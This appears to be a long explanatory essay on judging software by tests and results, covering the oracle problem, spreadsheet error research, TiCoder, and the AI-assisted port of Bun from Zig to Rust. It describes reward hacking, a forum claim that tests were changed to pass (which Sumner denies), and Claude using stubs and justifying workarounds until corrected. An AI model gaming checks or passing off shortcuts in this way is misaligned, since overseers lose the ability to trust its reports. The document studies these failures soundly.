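# Checking work by tests and results instead of expert inspection

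## What a check by results can and cannot tell you

An outcome-based check judges a piece of work by what it does or what results from it, without inspecting the work itself. People use these checks when they lack the skill or time to inspect. For example, a patient looks up a surgeon's survival figures, and an office manager compares a new spreadsheet's totals with last year's. These checks matter more in software now that AI systems write programs that nobody reads. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes "vibe coding", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name for asking an AI system for a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little or no review.

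Such checks take four main forms. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Outcome measurement records what happened to the people the work served, such as a surgeon's patients. Repeating an analysis shows whether a published finding recurs on the same data (reproduction) or on newly collected data (replication).

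### Splitting a bill

Suppose the treasurer of a walking club, who cannot program, asks an AI system for a function that splits a restaurant bill. She enters $90 and three diners, and the function returns $30 each. She enters $100 and four diners, and it returns $25 each. Both results match what she works out in her head.

The AI system is the producer here, meaning the person, team or system that makes the work. The treasurer lacks production skill, the knowledge she would need to write the function herself. Her inputs and expected results form a small test suite, which programmers would have a computer run automatically. An oracle, in testing, is whatever is used to judge whether an observed result is right, and hers is mental arithmetic. Her request, "split the bill equally", is the specification, the statement of what the work must do.

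Next she tries splitting $100 among three diners. The function returns $33.33 for each, which adds up to $99.99. Her calculator shows 33.333, so she accepts the result, and the restaurant ends up a cent short. If she wanted shares that add up to the bill, this is a false pass, which means the check accepted wrong work. A more careful function would return $33.34, $33.33 and $33.33. A test that expects $33.33 three times would fail that function, which is a false rejection of correct work. The same test produces both errors, and adding a hundred more like it would not help, because the expected value is wrong.

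Barr, Harman and colleagues define these errors precisely in their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They imagine a "ground truth" oracle G that is always right. A real oracle D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that it never accepts wrong behaviour, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it never rejects right behaviour. Lahiri reverses the two terms for specifications, calling a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the invalid ones. The terms "false pass" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

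### Why checking can cost less than making

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm them takes under a minute. For the very large numbers behind RSA encryption, Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, says that finding the solution is practically impossible, while confirming one takes a split second. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, gives the more familiar example of sudoku, which is slow to solve and quick to check. Anyone who can differentiate can also check a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, however the solver found it. Cook concludes that people can tolerate an unreliable AI system where checking is far easier than generating.

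In all these cases, someone can state the requirements for a right answer before any answer exists. The two factors must multiply to 8,051 and neither can be 1, and every row, column and box of the sudoku must hold each digit once. A person can check an answer against these rules without knowing the solver's technique. No comparable rule exists for a good summary of a long document. A reader must judge the summary or settle for a proxy measure, which is a quantity, such as the summary's length, that stands in for the result people want.

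A rule can also look complete and still accept a wrong program. Lahiri reports a formal specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none repeat. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. The fix was to also require that every element found in both lists appear in the result. The treasurer could make the same mistake by requiring only that the shares add up to the bill. A function that charged one diner everything would pass, so she would also have to require that no two shares differ by more than a cent.

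### The oracle problem

The treasurer's oracle is easy to come by, because she can divide 90 by three. Expected results are harder to get for most programs, and Barr and colleagues use "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input. By the time of their survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but Barr and colleagues complain that none of those advances settles whether the outputs are right. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case, programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which nobody would need if the answer were already known.

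The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how test results are judged. Of these, 317 concern formal specifications; 245 derive an oracle from something that already exists, such as a second program or an older version; 76 rely on signs of failure common to nearly all programs; and 56 address cases with no automatic oracle.

| Source of the verdict | How it works | For the bill-splitter | What it can miss |
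|---|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | A tool compares each output with a precise rule | Shares add up and differ by at most a cent | Whatever the rule leaves out |
| Second program | Someone else writes a version, and the two must agree | A friend's spreadsheet | Mistakes common to both |
| Relation between runs | Several results of one program must fit together | $90 among three and $180 among six give equal shares | Errors that preserve the relation |
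| Older version | The new version must reproduce old results | Last year's function | Faults in the old version |
| Obvious failure | A crash or a freeze counts as wrong | The function halts on zero diners | Plausible wrong numbers |
| A person | Someone judges each result | Mental arithmetic | Whatever that person does not know |

Some tests check a relation between runs instead of a known answer. A tester can check a program that computes powers of *e* without knowing the value of *e* to the power 0.3, because the results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1. But someone has to know that relation, and Barr and colleagues observe that people usually work such relations out by hand from the program's code. When they do, the check still takes some of the skill needed to produce the program. Checking a program against a second one can also mislead, because both may fail together. In *Who Verifies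 the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program tended to do so.

A user who cannot supply expected results may ask an AI system for those as well. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, note that writing them often takes deep domain knowledge, which makes the problem pressing for people who rely on AI-written code they cannot validate. Small models often get expected results wrong. *Nexus* (2025) examined the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and found that the expected output was at fault in 88.89% of them and the input in the rest. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), the expected outputs of two small open models matched those of accepted solutions between 28%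 and 59% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In a pilot on ten real bugs from one project, Ma and Eisty had five models write oracles from plain-language requirements alone. The best model agreed with the human-written oracle on about 89% of test cases and the weakest on about 66%, though so small a sample is weak evidence for a general rate.

A model that is shown the finished code tends to write tests for what the program does instead of what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code inherited the faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. If the treasurer's AI system writes its tests by looking at its own function, the tests will treat $33.33 three times as the correct answer.

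### What a clean run of tests is worth

A filled-in sudoku is a single answer, but a function has to be right for every bill that anyone will enter, and the tests try only some of them. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Edsger Dijkstra gave the example of a computer his university had bought, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such products, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible sample covers a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

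Larger programs are less likely to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra puts the chance that the whole program is correct at about p^N. With a thousand components at 99.9% each, that chance is about 37%. His remedy was to reason from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box, but that requires being able to read the work.

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions, and Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew them. When the possible inputs are few enough, trying all of them proves the program correct on them. For the bill-splitter, bills from one cent to $1,000 split among one to twenty diners make two million cases, few enough for a computer to run quickly. But the treasurer cannot supply two million expected answers, so she still faces the oracle problem and needs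 a rule that a machine can apply to each case.

When exhaustive testing isn't feasible, statistics gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the function fails on a fraction p of the bills people enter, and someone tests n bills drawn independently at random from that same stream. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce 300 straight passes at most about one time in twenty, so after such a run the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged this "rule of three" on surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who had not yet had a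 disaster of their own. Eypasch and colleagues took the rule from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper on whether everything is all right when nothing goes wrong.

The guarantee is modest, because a failure rate just under 1% still means nearly 10,000 wrong results in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Passing on 300 bills from tables of two to six people is little evidence that the function can handle a party of forty. The calculation also assumes that the oracle is right and that the producer did not know the test cases. A function that stored the 300 answers would pass every test and could fail on every other bill.

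### Building the right thing

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. In Barry Boehm's 1984 wording, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats, verification addresses the question "am I building the product right?" and validation addresses "am I building the right product?" Easterbrook (2010), in *the difference between verification and validation*, reprints an explanation he drafted for a NASA software-assurance facility in the 1990s. He wrote that verification helps to establish that software is high quality but does not ensure that it is useful.

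Sion and April state the relation in symbols. Let R be what people want, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the setting in which the program will run, and P the program. A correct development then needs two things:

- P ⊨ S: the program satisfies the specification.
- S ∧ W ⊨ R: the specification and the assumptions together guarantee what people want.

Tests drawn from S check only the first line. Suppose the treasurer's function follows her rule about cents perfectly and so passes every test. If the members who drank no wine expected to pay less, S was still wrong from the start. If the club travels to Japan, where cash has no unit smaller than the yen, W fails, and the function returns amounts that nobody can pay.

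Users often do not notice that a request can be read in more than one way. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while the other drops every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. Only the user knows which is right, so only the user can check the specification. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user to approve or reject a concrete result. In a small controlled study of 15 professional developers, the rate at which they judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. Because they were programmers, the figure may not apply to the treasurer, but she does not need to know programming to say whether $33.34, $33.33 and $33.33 is what she had in mind.

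### Four questions about any check

How much a pass is worth depends on who wrote the check, what it covers, whether the producer could see or influence it, and what happens after a false pass.

Sion and April measured how much it matters who writes a program's tests. An AI agent, the builder, wrote three small services from specifications, along with its own tests. A second instance of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, wrote another set, partly before seeing the code. The researchers then ran both sets against versions of the services containing 46 deliberate faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the independent tests caught 95.4%. The independent tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and the two sets tied on the other 34. The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the experiment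 revealed gaps in the builder's tests but could not show how often independent tests would stop a bad program from reaching users.

The study did find that the independent tests, when used as a gate for release, blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Much of this was the researchers' own mistake, since their software ran some tests without the inputs those tests needed. After the mistake was corrected, the gate still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, in some cases because a test required behaviour that the specification had left open.

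Coverage depends on which of a function's effects are checked, as well as on how many inputs are tried. The treasurer checks only the amounts on her screen, so her sums would not show whether the function also sends the diners' names to a stranger.

A producer who can see the tests can tailor the work to pass them. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Sion and April therefore have the verifier give the builder a failing example but keep the test itself hidden. A producer can also influence the check more directly, by choosing the expected values or editing a test that fails.

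The harm from a false pass varies most. The waiter finds a missing cent when counting the money, and the treasurer pays it herself. A surgeon whose first 300 operations went well may still have a complication rate near 1%, and the patient whose complication reveals this cannot have the operation undone.

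## People who cannot read code judging programs by their output

The treasurer checked her bill-splitter by looking at the amounts it returned, and spreadsheet users have worked this way for decades. A spreadsheet is a program, because each formula computes a value from other cells, but the screen shows the values and hides the formulas. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) estimates that managers and other professionals create hundreds of millions of spreadsheets each year, and most of these people taught themselves. Spreadsheets are therefore the longest record of how well people without programming skill judge programs by their output.

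### How many spreadsheets are wrong

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Professional programmers do only slightly better. In four large collections of industrial code inspections, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines had errors. So spreadsheet users are not unusually careless, but a single wrong cell can make the final total wrong.

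*Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) applies the same arithmetic to spreadsheets that Dijkstra applied to large programs. If 3.9% of distinct formulas are wrong and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error is about 63% in a spreadsheet with 25 distinct formulas and 98% in one with 100.

Audits of spreadsheets in daily use give similar results. Panko lists 85 spreadsheets that auditors examined for several days each, finding errors in 94% of them. Quicker audits find fewer errors. An earlier tally, in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), reports errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of its older audits used methods unlikely to catch the majority of errors. Its more recent audits found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets.

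Many of these errors do little harm. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two heads of spreadsheet auditing practices independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) argues that nobody can yet estimate the prevalence or impact of errors accurately, because researchers differ in what they count as an error and how they look for one. Most of the data behind the 94% figure also came from commercial auditing firms, whose clients' spreadsheets may not be typical.

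### Why their makers do not notice

In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) had 80 business-school students build a company's two-year income statement in a spreadsheet. Those who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko later showed one class these results and asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought theirs was among the few correct spreadsheets, well over half did.

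In a second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets, and Panko told about half of them how many earlier students had made errors on the same tasks. Of the students he warned, 25% got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the others. The evidence for this effect is weak, since the reported z of 1.78 gives a p-value of about 0.04 on a one-sided test and 0.075 on a two-sided one. Students also grew more confident as they worked, and their average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards. Panko's explanation is that people catch some of their mistakes and take this as a sign that few remain.

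According to *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), many users check a spreadsheet they have built with what Pryor calls the "sniff test", accepting it if the figures roughly match what they expected. A 2022 paper by Sarkar and co-authors on programming with language models describes the same habit among users of GridBook, a research spreadsheet that accepts formulas in ordinary language. These users judged the formulas by eyeballing the result.

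One of Panko's tasks shows what a sniff test can miss. Students had to price a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, built by a crew of two in three eight-hour days. Each worker earned $10 an hour plus 20% in benefits, lava rock cost $3 per cubic foot, and the bid had to add 30% to the cost.

- Labour: 2 workers × 24 hours × $10 × 1.2 = $576
- Rock: 240 cubic feet × $3 = $720
- Bid: $1,296 × 1.3 = $1,684.80

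A student who forgets the second worker gets a bid of $1,310.40, which looks just as reasonable. A builder who submitted it would earn $14.40 on the job instead of $388.80. In one study with this task, 53% of errors were omissions, nearly all of them a forgotten number of workers, days or hours. Panko attributes the high share partly to the way the task packed these numbers together, but he also notes that people rarely detect omissions afterwards. Here the person looking at the total also wrote the formula, and has usually still forgotten the same thing.

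Reading a spreadsheet's formulas catches only some of its errors. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found about 60% of the errors.

### Ticking the cells that look right

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues tried to make checking by eye more systematic with "What You See Is What You Test", a method that runs in a research spreadsheet called Forms/3. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, which means untested. When the user sees a value that looks right, she ticks the cell, and its border shifts towards blue. The borders of cells that feed into it also turn bluer, because a right answer is some evidence that those cells are right too. A border stays purple while the ticks cover only some of the ways the formulas depend on each other. For example, a formula that treats large and small orders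 differently needs a tick for each kind of order.

Users don't need to know any theory of testing to use the colours. The colours show where a user has looked, but she still has to decide whether each value is right. In *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006) report that people test more thoroughly and efficiently with this method, but that coming up with test cases can remain "a significant impediment", so they added software that generates the inputs.

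A later version also lets users mark a wrong value with a cross. The program then shades every cell that contributed to it, with the most suspect cells darkest. Each cross that reaches a cell counts two points against it, and each tick removes one. In *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization* (2003), Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues watched ten business students look for faults in two spreadsheets while thinking aloud. Five of the students had the shading. The researchers had planted five faults in each spreadsheet, and they gave the students a description of what it should do and one or two examples of correct results.

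When students noticed a wrong value, they traced it to a fault 79% of the time in the smaller spreadsheet and 43% of the time in the larger one. They found 16 faults that were in a different cell from the wrong value, always by following the links between cells rather than opening formulas at random. The shading led some of them to follow these links. One student who was stuck marked a cross, saw which cells darkened, and fixed the remaining three faults in seven minutes.

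The five students with the shading placed 241 ticks, 11 of them on wrong values. None of their crosses was wrong. They used a cross only when they were sure, but often ticked a cell when they were not. One student ticked an insurance premium with the words "I think that one's right for now".

A few mistaken ticks were enough to mislead three of the five students. One student ticked a midterm score as correct although its formula was faulty, and later put a cross on the total that depended on it. Because of his earlier tick, the program shaded the faulty cell no darker than the correct ones beside it, and he needed more than six minutes to find the fault. *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging* (Ruthruff and Burnett, 2005) cites a later study with worse results, in which nearly 25% of the participants' decisions about right and wrong values were mistaken, and these mistakes affected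 74% of their attempts to find faults.

These studies are small, and the students had a written description to check against. Pryor observes that most real spreadsheets have no specification.

### Answering yes or no about an example

With What You See Is What You Test, the user has to notice which values deserve attention. TiCoder, the research system that asks its user to approve or reject a concrete result, chooses the example for her. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

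1. The user asks for a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs, along with many possible tests, each of which pairs an input with an output.
3. The system runs every test on every candidate.
4. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly and asks the user if the output is right.
5. If she says yes, it drops the candidates that give a different output. If she says no, it drops those that give this one.
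6. It repeats the last two steps a few times, then shows her the surviving programs and the tests she approved.

The user can also reply that a question, such as one about the square root of −4, makes no sense, in which case the system drops nothing.

Fakhoury and colleagues take their main example from a standard set of beginners' programming tasks. The task is to write a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", with no number of sequences specified. Suppose the model writes three programs. Program A allows a capital letter at the start and any number of sequences, program B allows any number of lowercase sequences, and program C allows exactly two.

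| Input | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Aa_bb` | true | false | false | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb_cc` | true | true | false | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb` | true | true | true | 0 |

The score is the size of the smaller group of programs divided by the size of the larger, so an even split scores 1 and full agreement scores 0. The system might ask if `aa_bb_cc` should give true. A user who wants exactly two sequences says no, which leaves only program C. A user who wants any number says yes, which removes C. A question about `Aa_bb` then separates A from B. Neither user has to read code or notice beforehand that the request was ambiguous.

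Users can also miss an error that all the candidate programs share. If every program the model writes rejects accented letters, a test with `é` scores 0 because the programs agree, and it drops to the bottom of the list. A French user with an accent in her name might never learn that her program rejects it.

### What the TiCoder study measured

Lahiri calls the 15 participants professional developers, but Fakhoury and colleagues list nine of them as academics. Each participant did three tasks with a different assistant for each, and had up to 15 minutes per task. Every task had five candidate programs, four of them faulty, and the participant had to pick the correct one or say that none was correct. One assistant showed all five. Another first asked two yes-or-no questions and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed the same inputs as the second but asked the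 participant to supply the output.

| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Participant supplies the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Only the difference between 40% and 84% in the first column was statistically significant. The differences in time were not significant, but participants reported significantly less mental load with either kind of question.

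One task shows why supplying an answer is harder than approving one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it. Half of the participants who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. The yes-or-no version may have done well partly because its proposed answer on this task happened to be right.

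A wrong reply also does more harm in TiCoder than a wrong tick does in a spreadsheet, because it removes every program that handles that input correctly. The user can then succeed only by noticing that none of the remaining programs is right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested the method on hundreds of benchmark tasks. On one benchmark, asking the user a single yes-or-no question raised the share of tasks where GPT-4-32k's top-ranked program was correct from 67% to 82%. The "user" in these tests was a correct program that supplied the answers, so they treat the gain as an upper limit for real people. A real user might not know, for instance, what the 100th prime number is.

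The questions also usually left three or four programs to choose from. The participants could run and read the code to decide among them, which the treasurer could not do.

### Judging an explanation instead

Many people now ask an AI system to analyse data and receive a description of what it did without seeing the code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether business users can find the flaws in such descriptions. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who had degrees and used marketing data at work but had no professional experience of programming or data science. The participants read the explanations and results of eight analyses in which a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, analysed 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television maker.

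Virk and Liu tried to make the participants suspicious. Every task carried a note that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it, and the three best received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Participants still did not find any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions.

Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. When asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. When asked to explain sudden peaks in sales, it ignored holidays, and most of these marketing professionals missed that. They were better at noticing incorrect steps than omitted ones, which matches the spreadsheet research on omissions.

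Other results were hard for participants to judge. To show how well a model predicted sales, the AI reported a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. The explanation did not give the square root, about 11,573, which is the typical size of a miss in the units of the sales figures. A manager could have compared that with a normal week's sales. One chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results", and several participants asked for charts and concrete figures instead.

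In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed 18 people explanations in numbered steps and, for half of each person's tasks, added two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine participants who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw the alternatives. On some other tasks the alternatives seemed to help, even though they had little to do with the flaws people then found. The groups were too small to show which layout is best.

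None of these participants could run the program or try their own inputs, so the surveys measured how well people judge a method from a description. They do not show that checking outputs would have worked better. Someone who saw each week's predicted and actual sales side by side might have spotted a bad model, but no output would have shown the failure to consider prices other than $1,000.

### What approving an example leaves out

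To approve an example, a person has to know the right answer for that input. This requires no programming, but it can require most of the skill the program was supposed to replace. To confirm that $1,684.80 is the right bid for the wall, a builder has to work it out himself, and if he forgets the second worker, he will reject the correct program. Approval is most useful where people can recognise a right answer more easily than they can state the rule behind it, as with the text that had one underscore too many.

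Someone also has to think of the input to try. Suppose the treasurer's AI system turns her bill-splitter into a web page where members can see what they owe. She logs in, sees her own $33.34 and approves the page. If the page finds each account only by a member number in the web address, anyone who changes the number can read another member's account. She would reject the page if she saw member 12 looking at member 13's balance, but she may not know that people can edit the address, and so have no reason to try it.

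Some faults never appear in a single example. Suppose a member owes $100 and his two children each pay $20 of it at the same moment. For each payment, the program reads the balance as $100, subtracts $20 and stores $80, so one payment is lost. If the treasurer tests payments one at a time, the balance is always right. To find the fault, she would have to send many payments at once and compare the final balance with the money received. She could do this without reading any code, but only if she knew that simultaneous payments can interfere with each other. Fakhoury and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their method may not work where a test needs an elaborate set-up that the user cannot judge.

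## Bun: a million lines of AI-written code accepted on an existing test suite

Unlike the treasurer, who had to think of every test herself, the software developer Jarred Sumner already had about 60,000 tests. In May 2026 he relied on them to accept roughly a million lines of code that an AI system had written in 11 days.

The code was a new version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun kept using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or failing to free it at all. The language Rust prevents most such errors, either by refusing to compile the code or by freeing memory automatically. But Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would take three engineers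 about a year, during which they could fix nothing else.

Most of what outsiders know about the port comes from Sumner's account, and he has an interest in the outcome. He works at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He did much of the port with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun.

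### The size of the port and of the test suite

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Up to about 64 instances of Claude worked on the translation at once. They wrote all the Rust code before any of it worked, then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests. When Bun's servers first ran the whole suite, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were still failing. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. The merge added 1,009,272 lines, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

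Sumner gives the test suite's size for three of the six platforms and reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. An assertion is a single comparison of an actual result with an expected one.

| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS 14 | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows 2019 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

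The Linux figures come to about 23 assertions per test, so the suite covers far fewer than a million separate situations.

### Why the old tests worked on the new program

Bun's developers had written the suite in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so a test is much like a user's own program. For example, it might use Bun to read a configuration file and then compare the result with the expected one. The test works the same way whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. If the tests had been in Zig, Claude would have had to translate them too, and it could have carried the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests.

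This let the suite serve as the specification for the port. A conformance suite is a set of tests that any implementation of a system can run to show that it behaves as it should. Bun's suite now serves that purpose for a competitor too. According to OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*, a developer who opposes the use of AI has continued the Zig version under the name Buz and aims to pass all the new tests written for the Rust version.

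It is easier to determine the correct output for a port than for a new program, because the old version gives an answer for any input. But the test suite has answers only for inputs that someone thought to test, and some of those answers reflect accidents of the old version. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack space, the memory a program uses to keep track of nested work. The Rust version needed less stack space and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. The team corrected this false rejection by raising the depth to 200,000.

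Changes like this drew suspicion on the forum Hacker News, where a user called xiphias2 wrote that the port was solving its test failures "by changing the tests themselves". Sumner, posting as Jarred, denied this, saying that the merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and that no existing test had lost an assertion. xiphias2 welcomed the reply but wished Sumner had put the test changes in a separate proposal, where others could review them. Several people in the discussion had tried to look at the changes themselves and found that the merge was too large for GitHub to display.

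Sumner also mentioned five new tests that the team had added but left switched off. They recorded known bugs in the port that the team had not yet fixed and that no earlier test covered. So when Sumner merged the port, he already knew that it could pass the whole suite and still have new bugs.

### Regressions that the suite missed

By 8 July, six weeks before the stable release, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults that the port had introduced), and the team had fixed them all. He explains four of them. Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

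One of them broke Bun's development server, which refreshes a web page when the programmer edits a file. To do this it keeps a record of the project's files. A line of the Zig code added a file to this record and, in the same expression, checked that the file had landed in the right place. Simplified, the old and new lines were:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected_position)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected_position)
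```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code in its brackets, and the file gets added. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which programmers use during development. In release builds, which users download, the compiler removes the whole line, including the code that adds the file. Only a test on a release build could have revealed this, and it would have had to edit files in a project that used React and certain kinds of page, because refreshing failed only in some such cases.

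Another regression made Bun crash on damaged text. The UTF-16 encoding stores text in units of two bytes, so a file with an odd number of bytes has one left over. The Zig code ignored the extra byte, but the Rust function that replaced it stops the program. Correct UTF-16 text never has an odd number of bytes, so tests written from ordinary examples would not have exposed the problem, though a user whose download had broken off partway might have run into it.

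A third fault came from a number that Claude left as a placeholder. Bun keeps long file names in a list, and when the list is full it puts further names into overflow blocks. Each block in the Zig version held 2,048 names. The Rust version had 64, with a comment beside it describing the number as a "stand-in" until a later phase of the work. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 usable blocks:

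- Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names
- Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and Bun crashed. A test would have needed more than 270,000 file names to catch this, and nobody had a reason to write one while the limit was above eight million. The crash also exposed an older mistake in the Zig code, which miscounted the blocks by one. Few people could have triggered that mistake before. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of the list without warning. Unlike the other faults, the placeholder was easy to find by reading, since a search for "stand-in" would have turned it up.

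The last of the four only affected how text looked. When Bun listed packages to update, it showed the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. Bun marks colours in its messages with codes such as `<r>`. The Zig version processed these codes before inserting the package name. The Rust version processed them afterwards, so the end of the name's hyperlink interfered with the code that followed. A test could have caught the stray letter only by comparing the exact text of that screen with the hyperlink included.

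The rule of three does not apply to these results, because developers chose the tests instead of drawing them at random from real use, and Claude kept changing the code until they passed. The 1.39 million assertions with no failures therefore do not establish a failure rate below about two in a million, the bound the rule would give.

### The expert work around the tests

Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Other Claude instances then traced and recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which Rust, unlike Zig, requires programmers to make explicit. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

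For each change, one instance of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers could see the change but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner had them assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a data channel to a library that would close it a moment later, but Rust freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error before the merge. Separating the writer from the reviewer follows the same reasoning as Sion and April's independent tests. But the reviewers were all instances of Claude, so they may have tended to overlook the same things as the writer.

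Sumner also had to correct the process when Claude took shortcuts. When he asked it to get the code to compile, it used stubs, or empty stand-ins, to replace functions that would not compile. It also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. The tests would have exposed a stub in any function they ran, but a stub in an untested function could have gone unnoticed, as the placeholder for the overflow blocks did.

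Once the whole suite passed, he checked by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped, and tried several commands himself. He had also read much of the Rust code side by side with the Zig. This kind of reading is good for finding missing or altered code, but less suited to finding the regressions he describes as most common, where the two lines match but mean different things.

After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing of every part of Bun that interprets a file format or language. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Bun's fuzzer is guided by coverage, meaning it keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and varies it further. By July it had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

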